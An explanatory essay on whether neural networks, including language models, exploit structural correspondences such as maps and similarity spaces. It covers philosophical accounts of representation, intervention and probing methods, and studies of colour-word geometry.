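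The requirement also rules out irrelevant targets. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain uses the distances between the patterns, the asteroids play no part in explaining why the frog catches flies. The dispute over language models concerns a subtler case of the same kind. A model's activations for colour words may match the relations among colours, but the model may be relying on a match with the statistics of how people use those words. The match with the colours would then be a side effect. Both matches may be excellent, so measuring how good they are cannot settle which one the model's success depends on.

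Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, criticises views on which users' intentions determine what a model represents. If use alone determined the target, a map of Lisbon would become a map of Brussels when someone tried to find their way around Brussels with it. We want to say instead that they are misusing the map. A common answer is to count only the tasks that evolution, learning or training has shaped the system to perform, and not whatever someone does with it on one occasion.

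In the 1990s, the philosopher Robert Cummins held instead that a structure's content depends only on what it is isomorphic to, while its use determines its target. His view explains error as a mismatch between content and target. If a network uses the swapped activation values to stand in for the railway line, its mistake is the difference between their order and the line's. His view also allows a structure to have content that nothing has used yet, like an atlas that nobody has opened.

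In exchange, Cummins gives up the idea that a structure has only one content. The four values are isomorphic to any series of four things, such as four dates or four military ranks, so on his theory they represent all of these equally well. The drawer, with its objects ordered by weight, also represents the railway line. On this view, a network trivially contains a representation of the line, and the interesting claim is that the line is the target. To establish that, researchers would still have to find out what the network uses the values for.

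## When is a match in structure exploited?

People often find out about one thing by working on another with the same structure. The philosopher Chris Swoyer, who gave a general account of structural representation in 1991, called this surrogative reasoning. For example, someone who knows what two parcels each weigh can add the numbers instead of weighing the parcels together, because adding the numbers corresponds to combining the weights. Swoyer's account is broad enough to cover theories of linguistic meaning, the reduction of numbers to sets, and several kinds of mental representation.

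Someone who adds up weights knows what the numbers stand for. Nobody inside a brain or a neural network has that knowledge, so philosophers had to explain how a mechanism could use a structure that no one interprets. An example from the philosopher William Ramsey, a toy car, shows that this is possible. In the version that *Representations gone mental* (Morgan, 2013) describes, an S-shaped groove inside the car guides a rudder, which turns the wheels as the car rolls forward along an S-shaped road. The car cannot sense the road. It stays on course because the bends in the groove match the bends in the road, and a groove of another shape would steer it off.

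### What use contributes

An account of representation can try to explain why a state represents anything at all, or why it represents one thing rather than another. Facchin separates these questions in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* and finds that most philosophers who compare mental structures to maps are answering the first. Cummins is the clear exception, because in his 1996 theory structure alone determines what a state represents.

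Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie (2004) also base content on resemblance, but they count only physical relations among the vehicles. Physical relations can affect what happens next in a brain, so O'Brien and Opie hoped to explain how content could affect behaviour. But the restriction still allows far too many matches, because the objects in the drawer meet it when we order them by weight.

Nicholas Shea (2014, 2018) gives use a larger role than Cummins does. On his account, a relation among internal states represents a relation in the world when the match between the two explains how the system succeeds at its tasks. Use therefore helps determine content as well as the target. An internal structure that nothing has ever used would have content on Cummins's account but not on Shea's.

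They also disagree about whether structural correspondence is the only basis of representation. O'Brien and Opie wanted it to support mental representation in general. Shea thinks some states represent because they correlate with something and the system relies on the correlation. A vervet monkey's alarm call for eagles is an example. Monkeys that hear it need to know only that it goes with eagles, and they don't have to compare it with the leopard call.

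### Place cells as a map

The usual example of a structural representation uses the rat's place cells, which lie in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Having a cell for each place gives the rat only a set of position detectors, because a map also needs relations among the cells. The cells aren't physically laid out like a map either, since neighbouring cells are no more likely than others to stand for neighbouring places.

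However, cells that stand for nearby places tend to activate one another, so co-activation corresponds to nearness. Co-activation also seems to matter when the rat plans. Before the rat sets off along a path, the cells for places on that path often fire in the order it would reach them. Perhaps the rat runs through several routes like this and takes the one with the shortest sequence. If so, it uses co-activation as a stand-in for distance. In Shea's terms, correlation makes a single cell's firing represent a place, and structural correspondence makes the co-activation of two cells represent that their places are close together.

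The argument here depends heavily on the hypothesis that the rat chooses the shortest sequence. Shea treats this as a supposition, as does Artiga in *Understanding Structural Representations*. The recordings show that the sequences occur before the run, which is consistent with planning but doesn't show how the rat chooses.

### The causal reading

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, turn the idea that a system relies on a match into a causal claim. They use the philosopher James Woodward's definition of causation. Roughly, $X$ causes $Y$ if, in some circumstances, an intervention on $X$ alone would change $Y$. Here $X$ is the degree of structural correspondence between vehicle and target, and $Y$ is how well the system does its task. The system exploits the correspondence if interventions that raise $X$ also raise $Y$, and interventions that lower $X$ also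 lower $Y$.

For the rat, $Y$ could be how often it finds food in a maze without landmarks. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine putting a rat in a maze it has already learned and distorting the co-activation pattern, so that the map fits the maze less well. If the rat exploits the correspondence, it should find food less often, in proportion to the distortion.

They expect this to hold only within some range of $X$. A map that copied every detail of the ground would take too long to build and consult, and a statistical model that fits past data too closely predicts new data badly. A closer match may therefore stop helping, or even do harm, beyond a certain point.

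The four stations are a simple example of this pattern. One network compares activation values to tell which of two stations comes first, and its score is the number of pairs it gets right. It gets all six right with the original values, five after the swap of Birch and Cedar, and only one if we swap the values for Ash and Dale instead. Once the order is right, making the gaps between the values fit the distances more closely would improve the match but not the score, because the task depends only on order.

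### Does the vehicle do all the work?

One objection is that experimenters can't change a correspondence directly and have to change the map or the maze. It would then be simpler to say that the map's structure causes the rat's success, and to leave its relation to the maze out of the explanation.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply by distinguishing what a system does from whether it succeeds. Changing the rat's map changes its route, but whether the new route leads to food also depends on the maze. The same is true in the station example if the railway company rebuilds the line so that Cedar comes before Birch.

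| Activation values | Score when Birch comes before Cedar | Score when Cedar comes before Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Birch and Cedar swapped | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Swapping the values reverses the network's answer about Birch and Cedar in both columns, but it lowers the score on one line and raises it on the other. Someone could predict the score on either line from the number of matching pairs, but not from the activation values alone. Woodward requires causal relations to be systematic and to hold across a range of background conditions. The degree of match meets these requirements as a cause of success, but the vehicle's structure alone does not.

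This is a good reply about success, because success depends on both the system and its surroundings. But the match still has no extra influence over how the rat moves, since an inaccurate map affects its movements just as much as an accurate one.

### Why a thermostat is different

A fall in success when the match gets worse doesn't quite show that a network exploits the match. Suppose another network uses the four activation values only as labels. It has a stored answer for every pair of values and never checks which value is larger. If we swap the values for Birch and Cedar, this network mistakes each station for the other and gets the same question wrong as the network that compares values. Its score falls only because we mixed up its labels.

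To tell the two networks apart, we have to change the relations among the values while leaving each one a good label. We could replace 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 with 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, and update the stored answers to match. The network that uses the values as labels would then work as well as before. The network that compares values has no stored answers to update, and it would get three of the six pairs wrong.

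Gładziejewski and Miłkowski use a similar thought experiment to explain how a thermostat differs. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room gets warmer and switches the furnace on or off. Its shape at 33°C is closer to its shape at 34°C than to its shape at 17°C, so the relations among the shapes mirror those among the temperatures. The thought experiment replaces this strip with one whose shape at 33°C is closer to its shape at 17°C. The thermostat could still work perfectly, provided that the 33°C shape occurred only at 33°C and still put the furnace in the right state. The thermostat works because each shape occurs at the right temperature and has the right effect, and the relations among the shapes are a by-product.

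They call states like these detectors. Artiga's example is a simplified cell in a cricket's ear that responds to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose the cell fires 50 times faster when it is on than when it is off. A drug that raised the ratio to 100 would change the relation between the two states. If the states still tracked the presence and absence of ultrasound as reliably as before, the cricket would escape just as often.

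### Shea's two demands

For Shea, a correspondence is exploitable only if it meets one condition on the vehicles and another on the world. It is exploited if it also helps explain how the system performs its tasks.

A match in structure is exploited only if later processing is sensitive to the relation among the vehicles. If redder place cells stood for places further north, for example, a scientist could use the match but the brain could not, because its later processing is not sensitive to the cells' hue.

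The sensitivity must also be systematic, meaning that the relation has the same kind of effect whichever states it holds between. For instance, co-activation of any two place cells should count as one short step along a route. The relation must also exist independently of how later processing responds to it. Otherwise a list of stored answers would qualify too easily, since we could call two states "related" whenever the list gave them similar outputs.

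Requiring that a match be exploited can rule out the structure that looks most like a map. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. Artiga mentions that this may be because strongly connected cells need less energy if they sit close together. If that is the only reason for the layout, moving the cells without changing their connections would not impair vision. The layout would then be unexploited, while the rat would still rely on a relation among its scattered place cells.

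The corresponding relation in the world has to matter for the system's tasks, as distance between places does when a rat looks for a short route to food. Shea adds that this relation must help explain the system's behavior directly. Even if co-activation matched differences in light intensity better than it matched distance, it would still represent distance, because light could help explain the rat's choice of route only through its link with distance.

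The closest match is therefore not always the one being exploited. If a language model's activations match both the world and the statistics of its training text, the better candidate is the match that more directly explains the model's success. Which match that is depends on what counts as success for a trained network.

Shea's conditions also exclude some orderly signals. A honeybee's dance shows other bees which way to fly, and similar dances stand for similar directions. But a bee that follows a dance uses only that dance and doesn't compare it with others, so the relations among dances don't affect where it goes. A network could treat latitude the same way, using the activation for Oslo only to output Oslo's latitude. It would start to exploit relations among cities if it compared the activations for Oslo and Nairobi to determine which is further north.

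### Maps and detectors may differ only in degree

Several critics deny that there is a sharp line here. Morgan takes the psychologist Randy Gallistel's account as the strongest version of structural representation. It requires that an internal system correspond in structure to an external one, that the external system's causal influence sustain this correspondence, and that the correspondence be used to control behaviour. A thermostat's strip seems to meet all three conditions, as do the temperature-sensitive neurons that help fruit flies avoid heat. Morgan adds that all measurement depends on a structural correspondence. For example, we can tell the height of the sun from the length of a tree's shadow only because lengths correspond to heights.

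Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, also treat the difference as one of degree. They argue that the two kinds are on a par in explaining how content can have a causal role and what makes it determinate. *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* likewise treats a thermometer as a simple one-dimensional case.

Critics who blur the line draw different conclusions. Morgan thinks structural representations may be genuine, but that they occur even in plants and are not distinctively mental. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, uses the overlap to argue that structural representations are not representations. A gun's firing pin reliably indicates that someone has pulled the trigger, and its designers put it there for that reason, but it is only a link in a causal chain. Facchin argues that detectors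 are also only causal links, and that some of them satisfy even the most demanding account of structural representation.

Artiga thinks that critics and defenders are partly misunderstanding each other because "exploited" has at least five meanings. Each row of the table adds a requirement to the ones above it, except the row on the bees' learning, which replaces the use of separate states with the use of relations.

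| What the system does | Artiga's example |
|---|---|
| Uses separate states, each of which matches something | A cricket's cell for detecting bats |
| Uses relations among its states | Bees that learn to link a colour with nectar |
| Has a component that responds to those relations | Neurons that fire in step to show that "yellow" and "round" belong to one object |
| Performs several kinds of operation on its states | Animals that compare a stored view with the current one to find food |
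| Does this without being driven by current input | A rat's place cells during planning |

Detectors clearly count in the first row's sense. They don't necessarily count if relations have to matter, and Artiga argues that light-sensitive cells also fail this test if we can explain their work with a list of light levels, firing rates and effects.

The thermostat is a less clear case than it seems. A real thermostat needs only one electrical contact because a warmer room always bends the strip further. If the strip's shapes were matched to temperatures in a scrambled order, the device would need more complicated wiring to respond correctly. The orderly relation among the shapes therefore helps to explain why such a simple device works. If a dial moves the contact, the contact's position also stands for the desired temperature. The device then responds to the distance between strip and contact,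 which corresponds to the difference between the actual and desired temperatures, so a relation between two states affects what the furnace does. This structure is very small compared with a rat's map, but the difference is one of degree.

### Running the model without the world

Defenders of the distinction also argue that detectors and structural representations differ in where control comes from. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski compare two people crossing a city. One knows the route by heart and turns at landmarks, such as a church, and the other follows satellite navigation. Landmarks control the first person's turns, while the second person's turns depend on a stored map and on what the device computes from it. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski think detectors work like navigation by landmarks, because a detector only reacts, whereas a structural representation gives the system an internal source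 of control.

Exploitation is easiest to see when a system runs its model offline, with no current input to drive it. A sleeping rat's place cells, for example, can fire in sequences that correspond to routes. The mechanism exploits this correspondence only if it transforms the internal structure, uses the result for something such as choosing a route, and succeeds to the extent that the transformation resembles what would really happen. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski don't require all use to be offline, since satellite navigation works during the journey. They also expect real systems to need detectors, which can correct the model when it drifts from the facts.

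Artiga doubts that offline use can distinguish structural representations from detectors. An animal's internal clock can keep time for days without light, yet it may only be a detector of the time of day. The ability to deal with absent things is also a good reason to call something a representation, whether or not that ability depends on structure. So if the rat's map is a convincing example because it can be used offline, its structural correspondence may matter less. Artiga sees a dilemma, because a weak definition of structural representation includes detectors, while a strong one depends mainly on extra features that needn't occur together.

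### How demanding should "exploited" be?

The dilemma is serious for anyone who thinks structural representations form a natural kind and are representations because of their structure. It matters less for deciding whether a particular network relies on a particular correspondence. The best standard for deciding that is close to Shea's, and the causal reading serves as evidence. Later processing must be systematically sensitive to a relation among the internal states, and the system's success must depend on how well that relation matches a relation in the target.

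A weaker requirement would be too easy to meet. If it were enough for separate states to match separate things, every useful detector would count as a model of its domain. It is also not enough for a network to use relations if none of its components respond to them. The network trained on train announcements, for instance, might learn only to activate "Birch" after "Ash". This association reflects the fact that the stations are neighbours, and it helps the network predict the next name. But the network may be unable to use it for anything else, such as counting the stops between Ash and Dale. Calling the association a model of the line would remove the distinction between a model and a summary statistic before anyone had investigated it.

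Requiring offline use would be too strict for maps, since a driver who checks a road map at every junction is exploiting it. The requirement is also hard to apply to language models, because they compute only in response to an input, but that input is usually about things far from the computer. Offline use, or at least an internally driven series of steps, is better evidence for a simulator, because a system that can work through actions nobody has taken must do more than react to its current state.

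Exploitation in this sense still comes in degrees. A network that compares only neighbouring stations relies on three of the six order relations between stations, while one that can compare any two relies on all six. A thermostat with a dial may rely on a single relation. Anyone who claims that a network exploits a structural correspondence should therefore name the relation and the task, and say how much of the network's success depends on the match.

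## How can exploitation be tested inside a network?

A standard for exploitation is useful in research only if researchers can measure whether a network meets it. They can read a network's activations, change them and compare the outputs. Li and colleagues based their definition of a world model on these methods so that experiments can test each part. The definition covers current states, but exploitation also involves relations and success, which need further tests.

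### A world model as a diagram

Li and colleagues treat a network as part of a chain:

$$W \xrightarrow{\ \alpha\ } X \xrightarrow{\ f_1\ } Z \xrightarrow{\ f_2\ } Y$$

$W$ is the world, and $\alpha$ is the process that turns it into the data $X$ that the network receives. The network's earlier layers, $f_1$, compute the activations $Z$, and its later layers, $f_2$, turn these into the output $Y$. A world model $M$ is a simplified picture of the world that we can reach by two routes. A map $\varphi$ leads to it directly from the world, and a map $g$, such as a linear probe, leads to it from the activations. The two routes must agree for every state $w$ of the world:

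$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w)))$$

Both maps must be simple, since otherwise anyone could pick an arbitrary $g$ and define $\varphi$ to match the result. For $g$, "simple" usually means linear. For $\varphi$, it may only mean that people can apply the rule, as when readers judge whether a review is positive. Trained networks rarely satisfy an equation exactly, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation as evidence that the model explains part of the network's behaviour.

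Suppose a walker starts at place 0 on a ring of five places, numbered 0 to 4, and steps right or left. Each right step leads to the next number, and from 4 back to 0. A network receives the list of steps, with 1 for right and −1 for left, and outputs whether the walker is at place 0. The table gives two ways for the network to track the walker's place. The ring network has two activations, which serve as coordinates and put the places at the corners of a regular pentagon. The label network has five activations and turns on a different one for each place.

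| Place | Ring network | Label network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.31, 0.95 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.81, 0.59 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | −0.81, −0.59 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0.31, −0.95 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |

Here $W$ is the walk, $X$ is the list of steps, and $Y$ is the answer. $M$ is the pentagon, and $\varphi$ sends each walk to the corner that represents the place where it ends. In the ring network, $g$ only has to copy the two activations, so the routes agree and the network contains a world model.

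The ring network's model is *learned* if no equally simple function recovers it straight from the input. We can check this with two-step walks. Two lefts lead to place 3, two rights lead to place 2, and one of each leads home in either order. Any weighted sum of the steps must have the same total over the first two walks as over the two mixed walks, because both pairs contain the same steps in the same positions. But the first activation adds up to −1.62 for places 3 and 2, and to 2 for home counted twice, so no linear function of the input can produce the pentagon. On a straight road, by contrast, a model of the walker's position would not be learned, because the position is right steps minus left steps, which is already a weighted sum of the input.

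A network's inputs can contain much more information than they seem to. Li and colleagues give an example based on a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens. Suppose $n$ numbers describe the state of a system, the state changes by a smooth rule, and an observer records only one number at each moment. Under mild conditions, windows of $2n+1$ consecutive readings form a smoothly deformed copy of the whole system. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and its speed, so five readings in a row are usually enough. Finding such a copy inside a network that predicts the next reading is therefore weak evidence of learning, because the copy was already in the data.

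The model is *emergent* if no simple function recovers it from the output. The answers "home" and "not home" don't distinguish places 1 to 4, so the ring network's model is emergent. If the task were to name the place, any successful network would have to output the position, so finding it in the activations would be unsurprising.

The model is *causal* if it determines some varying aspect of the output. For example, if the walker is at place 2 and we replace the ring network's activations with 1 and 0, the network should answer "home". If the network also had to report the direction of the last step, the place would determine only half of the output. The model would still be causal, but it would not be what Li and colleagues call "causally complete".

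Finally, a *local* model holds only for some states of the world. The ring network might track the state correctly for 20 steps and then fail. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

### What the definition leaves out

The label network meets the same conditions, although its activations contain no ring. Its five labels are all equally far apart, so place 1 is no closer to place 2 than to place 3. But a linear probe can assign any corner to each label, so it will recover the pentagon perfectly. Replacing one label with another also changes the answer as predicted. To tell the two networks apart, we can fit the probe on four places and test it on the fifth. The probe will find the missing corner in the ring network but not in the label network, where the fifth activation was always off during fitting.

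Part of a causal model may also be unused. The ring network can answer correctly just by checking whether its first activation is above 0.5. The second activation then doesn't affect the answer, but the answer still depends only on the place, so the condition holds.

The definition also leaves out transitions between states. A network could count the right and left steps at the end and work out the place from the totals, without representing a move from one place to the next. If the network instead carries its state forward from step to step, we can test for transitions. Midway through a walk, we set the activations to those for place 3, supply a right step and check whether the activations for place 4 appear. In the ring network, the same operation moves the activations from any place to the next, because a right step always turns the pair of activations by 72 degrees.

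The conditions that a world model be learned, emergent and causal also don't require the network to succeed at its task. If the final layer answered "home" at place 3 instead of place 0, the network would fail, but its world model would still meet all three conditions.

### Testing for relations and success

Williams splits exploitation into two questions that cover most of these gaps. The first, causal sensitivity, is whether later processing responds to the relation among the internal states. The second, success relevance, is whether the system's success depends on how well that relation matches the target. He notes that Kevin Meng and colleagues traced the effects of changing particular activations in a 2022 study but did not test sensitivity to relations between them.

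Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that attention gives transformers the computations on relations that structural representation requires. Attention lets one position in a sequence draw on others. Its core operation multiplies two lists of numbers item by item and adds the products. If the ring network followed two walkers, this sum would be 1 when they were in the same place, 0.31 when they were neighbours and −0.81 otherwise, so the network could use it to tell whether they were neighbours. In the label network, the sum is 0 for any two different places, so the network would need additional weights that amount to a stored list of neighbours.

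To test success relevance, we can change the target and leave the network alone. If someone adds a sixth place to the ring, the ring network will wrongly answer "home" after five steps to the right. Its internal structure hasn't changed, but it no longer matches the ring.

Language models are harder to test because their activations may match both the world and the statistics of text. Williams proposes changing the activations so that they match one more closely than the other, and comparing how the changes affect the model's success. This requires a case where the world and the statistics differ. Capital cities are probably one, since "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". He argues that what should count as success depends partly on how the model was trained.

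Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers three criteria for when activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe that works on new examples shows that the information is present. To show that the system uses it, researchers must reduce the information without otherwise changing the activations, and performance must get worse. Since nobody knows how the later layers decode the information, Harding requires the intervention to make every plausible probe less certain, not just the one the researchers trained. *Use and usability* (2026) similarly warns that information in a convenient format may not be a representation if no other part of the system receives it.

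Misrepresentation helps explain a model's errors. In one of Harding's examples, a model classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it has misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, changing the activations for "waltzes" to those for a noun should make the model classify the sentence as grammatical.

Harding's criteria can hold without any structural correspondence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies them to a small network with a variable that tracks whether two faces show the same expression. A single state stands for this relation, but the variable still meets the criteria because it carries information about the relation, the network uses it, and a wrong value can lead to a wrong answer.

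Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to tying representation to success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but is still using a map. A map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else works for a driver who stays on highways. Yetman therefore requires only that a representation enable robust behaviour related to what it represents. The reversed map is a good reason not to define all representation by success, but when there are several candidate correspondences, success is still the best guide to which one the system exploits. The highway map also suggests that researchers testing for exploitation should distort the part of the structure that the task depends on.

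### From countries to capitals

An early experiment on a language model came close to testing sensitivity to a relation. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 24 layers, in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They gave it a question about the capital of France with the answer, then asked for the capital of Poland. They converted the activations at each layer into a prediction, and the top candidate was "Poland" up to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19.

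The change came from the layer's feed-forward network, which adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the running activations. If $x$ is the state that yields "Poland" and $o$ is the added vector, then $x + o$ yields "Warsaw". The researchers saved $o$ and used it in a context unrelated to capitals, a repeating string of random words ending in a country. When the country was "China", the model would normally have continued the pattern, but it predicted "Beijing" after the researchers replaced the feed-forward outputs in layers 18 to 23 with $o$.

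The researchers applied the same difference to many starting states, and it tended to have the same kind of effect on each. We would have no reason to expect this if the model only stored a list of capitals, with a separate entry for each country. A model with such a list would still pass a test that swapped the whole state for "Poland" with the state for "China", because that tests only whether the model responds to individual states.

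Across 248 countries and territories, the intervention raised the correct capital on average from about tenth place among the model's predictions to about third, but made it the top prediction in only 21.3% of cases. In about 37%, it had no real effect, perhaps because the model only weakly associated less common countries with their capitals. Sometimes it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. The same method worked better for capitalising words (53.5%) and worse for putting verbs into the past tense (7.8%). The effect on capitals was weaker in GPT-J, a larger model. The researchers found no sign of the mechanism for relations that are not one-to-one, and it seemed to play no part when the answer was already in the prompt.

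This is decent evidence that GPT-2 Medium is sensitive to a relation, because $o$ came from the model's own processing. But the researchers supplied $o$ in the new contexts, so the success with China doesn't show that the model normally finds Beijing this way. Williams speculates that such models calculate the difference between "France" and "Paris" and apply it to "Poland". That would be a clearer use of the relation, but the experiment didn't test it. It also didn't test success relevance. Merullo and colleagues compare the mechanism to arithmetic on older word vectors, which come from text statistics alone. The vector might therefore match a pattern in how people use the names of countries and capitals, and match the political relation only as a result.

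### Why interventions can mislead

An intervention can make a network produce the right answer in a way it doesn't normally use. Suppose we try to move the walker from place 1 to place 0 by changing only the ring network's first activation, from 0.31 to 1. The second activation stays at 0.95, and no walk produces that pair of values. The network's response may then be poor evidence of how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range.

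This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a pathway that the network normally never uses. In an example by Grant and colleagues, a circuit assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. Natural members of class A activate only the first or second unit. When the researchers add the average difference between classes A and B to two members of class B, the circuit assigns both to class A. For one of them, it does so only because the third unit becomes active.

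Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test sentences. The researchers then trained a search procedure to find a direction in the activations that switches the model's choice between "he" and "she". When the pathways worked by pushing individual units outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of the procedure's successes depended mainly on those pathways. When the researchers excluded the genuine direction, the procedure still succeeded on 8 to 26% of examples, mostly through planted pathways.

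Such cases may be rare in practice. In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on units outside their normal range. But their check caught at most 2.6% of cases where a planted pathway worked through unusual combinations of normal values. Measuring how far edited activations are from natural ones doesn't solve the problem either, because on the pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

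Many different changes may also have the same effect. When the walker is home, almost any large change to the ring network's activations will produce "not home", so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence that we found the right structure. It helps to compare the change with random changes of the same size, and to predict a specific new answer. A random vector is unlikely to turn China into Beijing and also turn other countries into their capitals. There may also be more than one genuine direction. In one unmodified model, Liu and Chen excluded the direction they had found and the activations' main direction of variation, and a new search still succeeded on 24 to 33% of examples. They found no sign of a wrong mechanism, which suggests that the information was spread over several directions.

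Failed interventions are ambiguous too, because a transformer can build and use a structure over several layers. Later layers may restore what an edit to one layer removed. Li and colleagues explain that a probe may find a model at a single layer even though edits at several layers control it better, as happened with Othello-GPT. Merullo and colleagues found that they had to replace several layers' outputs at once. But each additional edit makes the network more likely to end up in an unnatural state.

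### A checklist

Anyone who claims that a network exploits a structural correspondence should be able to answer these questions:

1. Which relation among the activations matches which relation in the domain, and for what task?
2. Does a simple probe work on items or regions left out of its training, and does it do better on the activations than on the input or simple word counts?
3. Is the structure more than a restatement of the output that the task requires?
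4. Do interventions produce the specific change predicted, beat random changes of the same size, and keep the activations close to their natural range?
5. Does the relation have the same kind of effect across many different states?
6. Does success depend on the match with the target, and more so than on the match with a rival such as word statistics?
7. Does the evidence concern current states only, or also how they change under actions?

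## Do matching patterns of similarity show shared content?

The relation that researchers compare most often is similarity. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman pointed out that the brain's state for a square need not itself be square. It should, however, be more closely related to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. They called this a second-order isomorphism, because it holds between relations and not between single states and single things. It is a structural correspondence in which the preserved relation is "these two are more alike than those two". Let $x_i$ be the state for item $i$, $d_V$ the distance between states and $d_H$ the dissimilarity between items. The correspondence is perfect when, for all items,

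$$d_V(x_i,x_j) < d_V(x_k,x_l) \text{ if and only if } d_H(i,j) < d_H(k,l).$$

### Comparing distances among four colours

Neuroscientists turned this idea into a standard method because it avoids an awkward problem. A computer model of vision and a brain scan both produce long lists of numbers, but nobody knows which unit of the model goes with which point in the scan. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed comparing patterns of distances instead, which only requires that both systems respond to the same items. The method has three steps:

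1. Present the same items to both systems and record each response as a list of numbers.
2. Within each system, calculate the distance between the responses for every pair of items. The table of these distances is the system's dissimilarity matrix.
3. Calculate how well the two matrices correlate, for example by comparing the rank order of their entries.

Suppose a small network has two activations, with values (1, 1) for "red", (2, 1) for "orange", (4, 1) for "yellow" and (4, 5) for "green". The table compares the six distances between these points with invented figures for how different the colours look.

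| Pair | Difference in appearance | Distance in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Red, orange | 2 | 1.0 |
| Orange, yellow | 3 | 2.0 |
| Yellow, green | 4 | 4.0 |
| Red, yellow | 5 | 3.0 |
| Orange, green | 7 | 4.5 |
| Red, green | 9 | 5.0 |

A common score for step 3 is Kendall's tau. There are 15 ways to pick two rows and ask which has the larger entry. The columns agree in 14 cases and disagree in one (yellow–green against red–yellow), so

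$$\tau = \frac{14 - 1}{15} \approx 0.87.$$

A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated matrices score about 0. The researcher fixes both the distance measure and the pairing of responses with items before looking at the result, so a high score is harder to get than a match that uses Newman's invented relations.

### Colour words in language models

Colour is a natural test for text-trained networks because psychologists have measured the differences people perceive between colours. The CIELAB colour space gives each colour three coordinates (lightness, red against green, and blue against yellow), and distances in this space roughly match perceived differences.

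Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared this space with three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They used a survey in which 51 people had named each of 330 colour chips. For each of the 18 most common names, they averaged the coordinates of the chips that people had given that name. They then averaged each model's activations for each name over 366 simple sentences, using the same household objects for every colour.

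The best layers reached a tau of 0.24 in BERT, 0.19 in RoBERTa and 0.23 in ELECTRA. A tau of 0.24 means that the two spaces order a pair of distances the same way in about 62% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. When RoBERTa received colour names without sentences, one layer reached 0.33, but the average over all layers was only 0.02. The agreement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, so it was not due to chance, but it was coarse. Violet was close to purple and lavender and far from olive and black in both spaces, but the finer order within such clusters did not consistently match.

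FastText, a set of simple word vectors learned from which words occur near each other, scored 0.23. By this measure, the language models had learned almost nothing about colour similarity beyond what such vectors contain.

Abdou and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict the chips' coordinates, and here the language models did somewhat better. Their highest selectivity was 0.76 to 0.78, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for fastText and simple word counts. But a linear probe could recover much of colour space from the naming survey alone. To get activations for a chip, the researchers averaged the activations for the names people had given it, weighted by how many people used each name. A chip that half the people called "blue" and half called "green" was therefore already halfway between the two. Averaging 18 arbitrary vectors in the same way would preserve these proportions too. The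 control task could not reveal this problem, because shuffling the chips' coordinates also destroys their relationship to the naming proportions.

Researchers have since looked at newer models. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) mentions related findings for other language models. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023) reports that an algorithm used the colour similarities of people and of OpenAI's GPT-4 to match the colours between them, without labels showing which colour was which.

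The most recent study, *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026), is less encouraging. It examined every layer of five text-only models and one model that also accepts images, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA turns each system's distances into a table of similarities, subtracts the averages, multiplies matching entries and scales the total so that a perfect match gives 1. On samples of 122 English colour descriptions, the text-only models' scores peaked at 0.20 to 0.26 and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. In three of the five, the peak was always at layer 0, which holds the word vectors before the network has processed any context. Descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", had peak scores three to four times higher than those without one, such as "dull teal".

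The models' colour geometry was more similar across languages than it was to CIELAB. At layer 0, the average score between pairs of languages was 0.56 to 0.71, depending on the model. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the shared structure reflects how people name colours rather than how they look.

A layer can contain colour information even when its overall match is weak. A linear probe on the sixth layer of one model, Mistral-7B, still separated warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy. Loyola and colleagues also argue that layers with a better match to CIELAB support better performance on colour tasks. The evidence for this is thin, since only 15 of the 120 correlations they calculated were statistically significant.

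### Churchland against Fodor and Lepore

The philosopher Paul Churchland held that a state's position in a similarity space fixes its content. His example was a space of faces, with a dimension for each feature that makes faces look alike or different, such as nose width. On this view, two people share a concept if their concepts occupy corresponding positions, so a perfect match between their patterns of similarity would show shared content.

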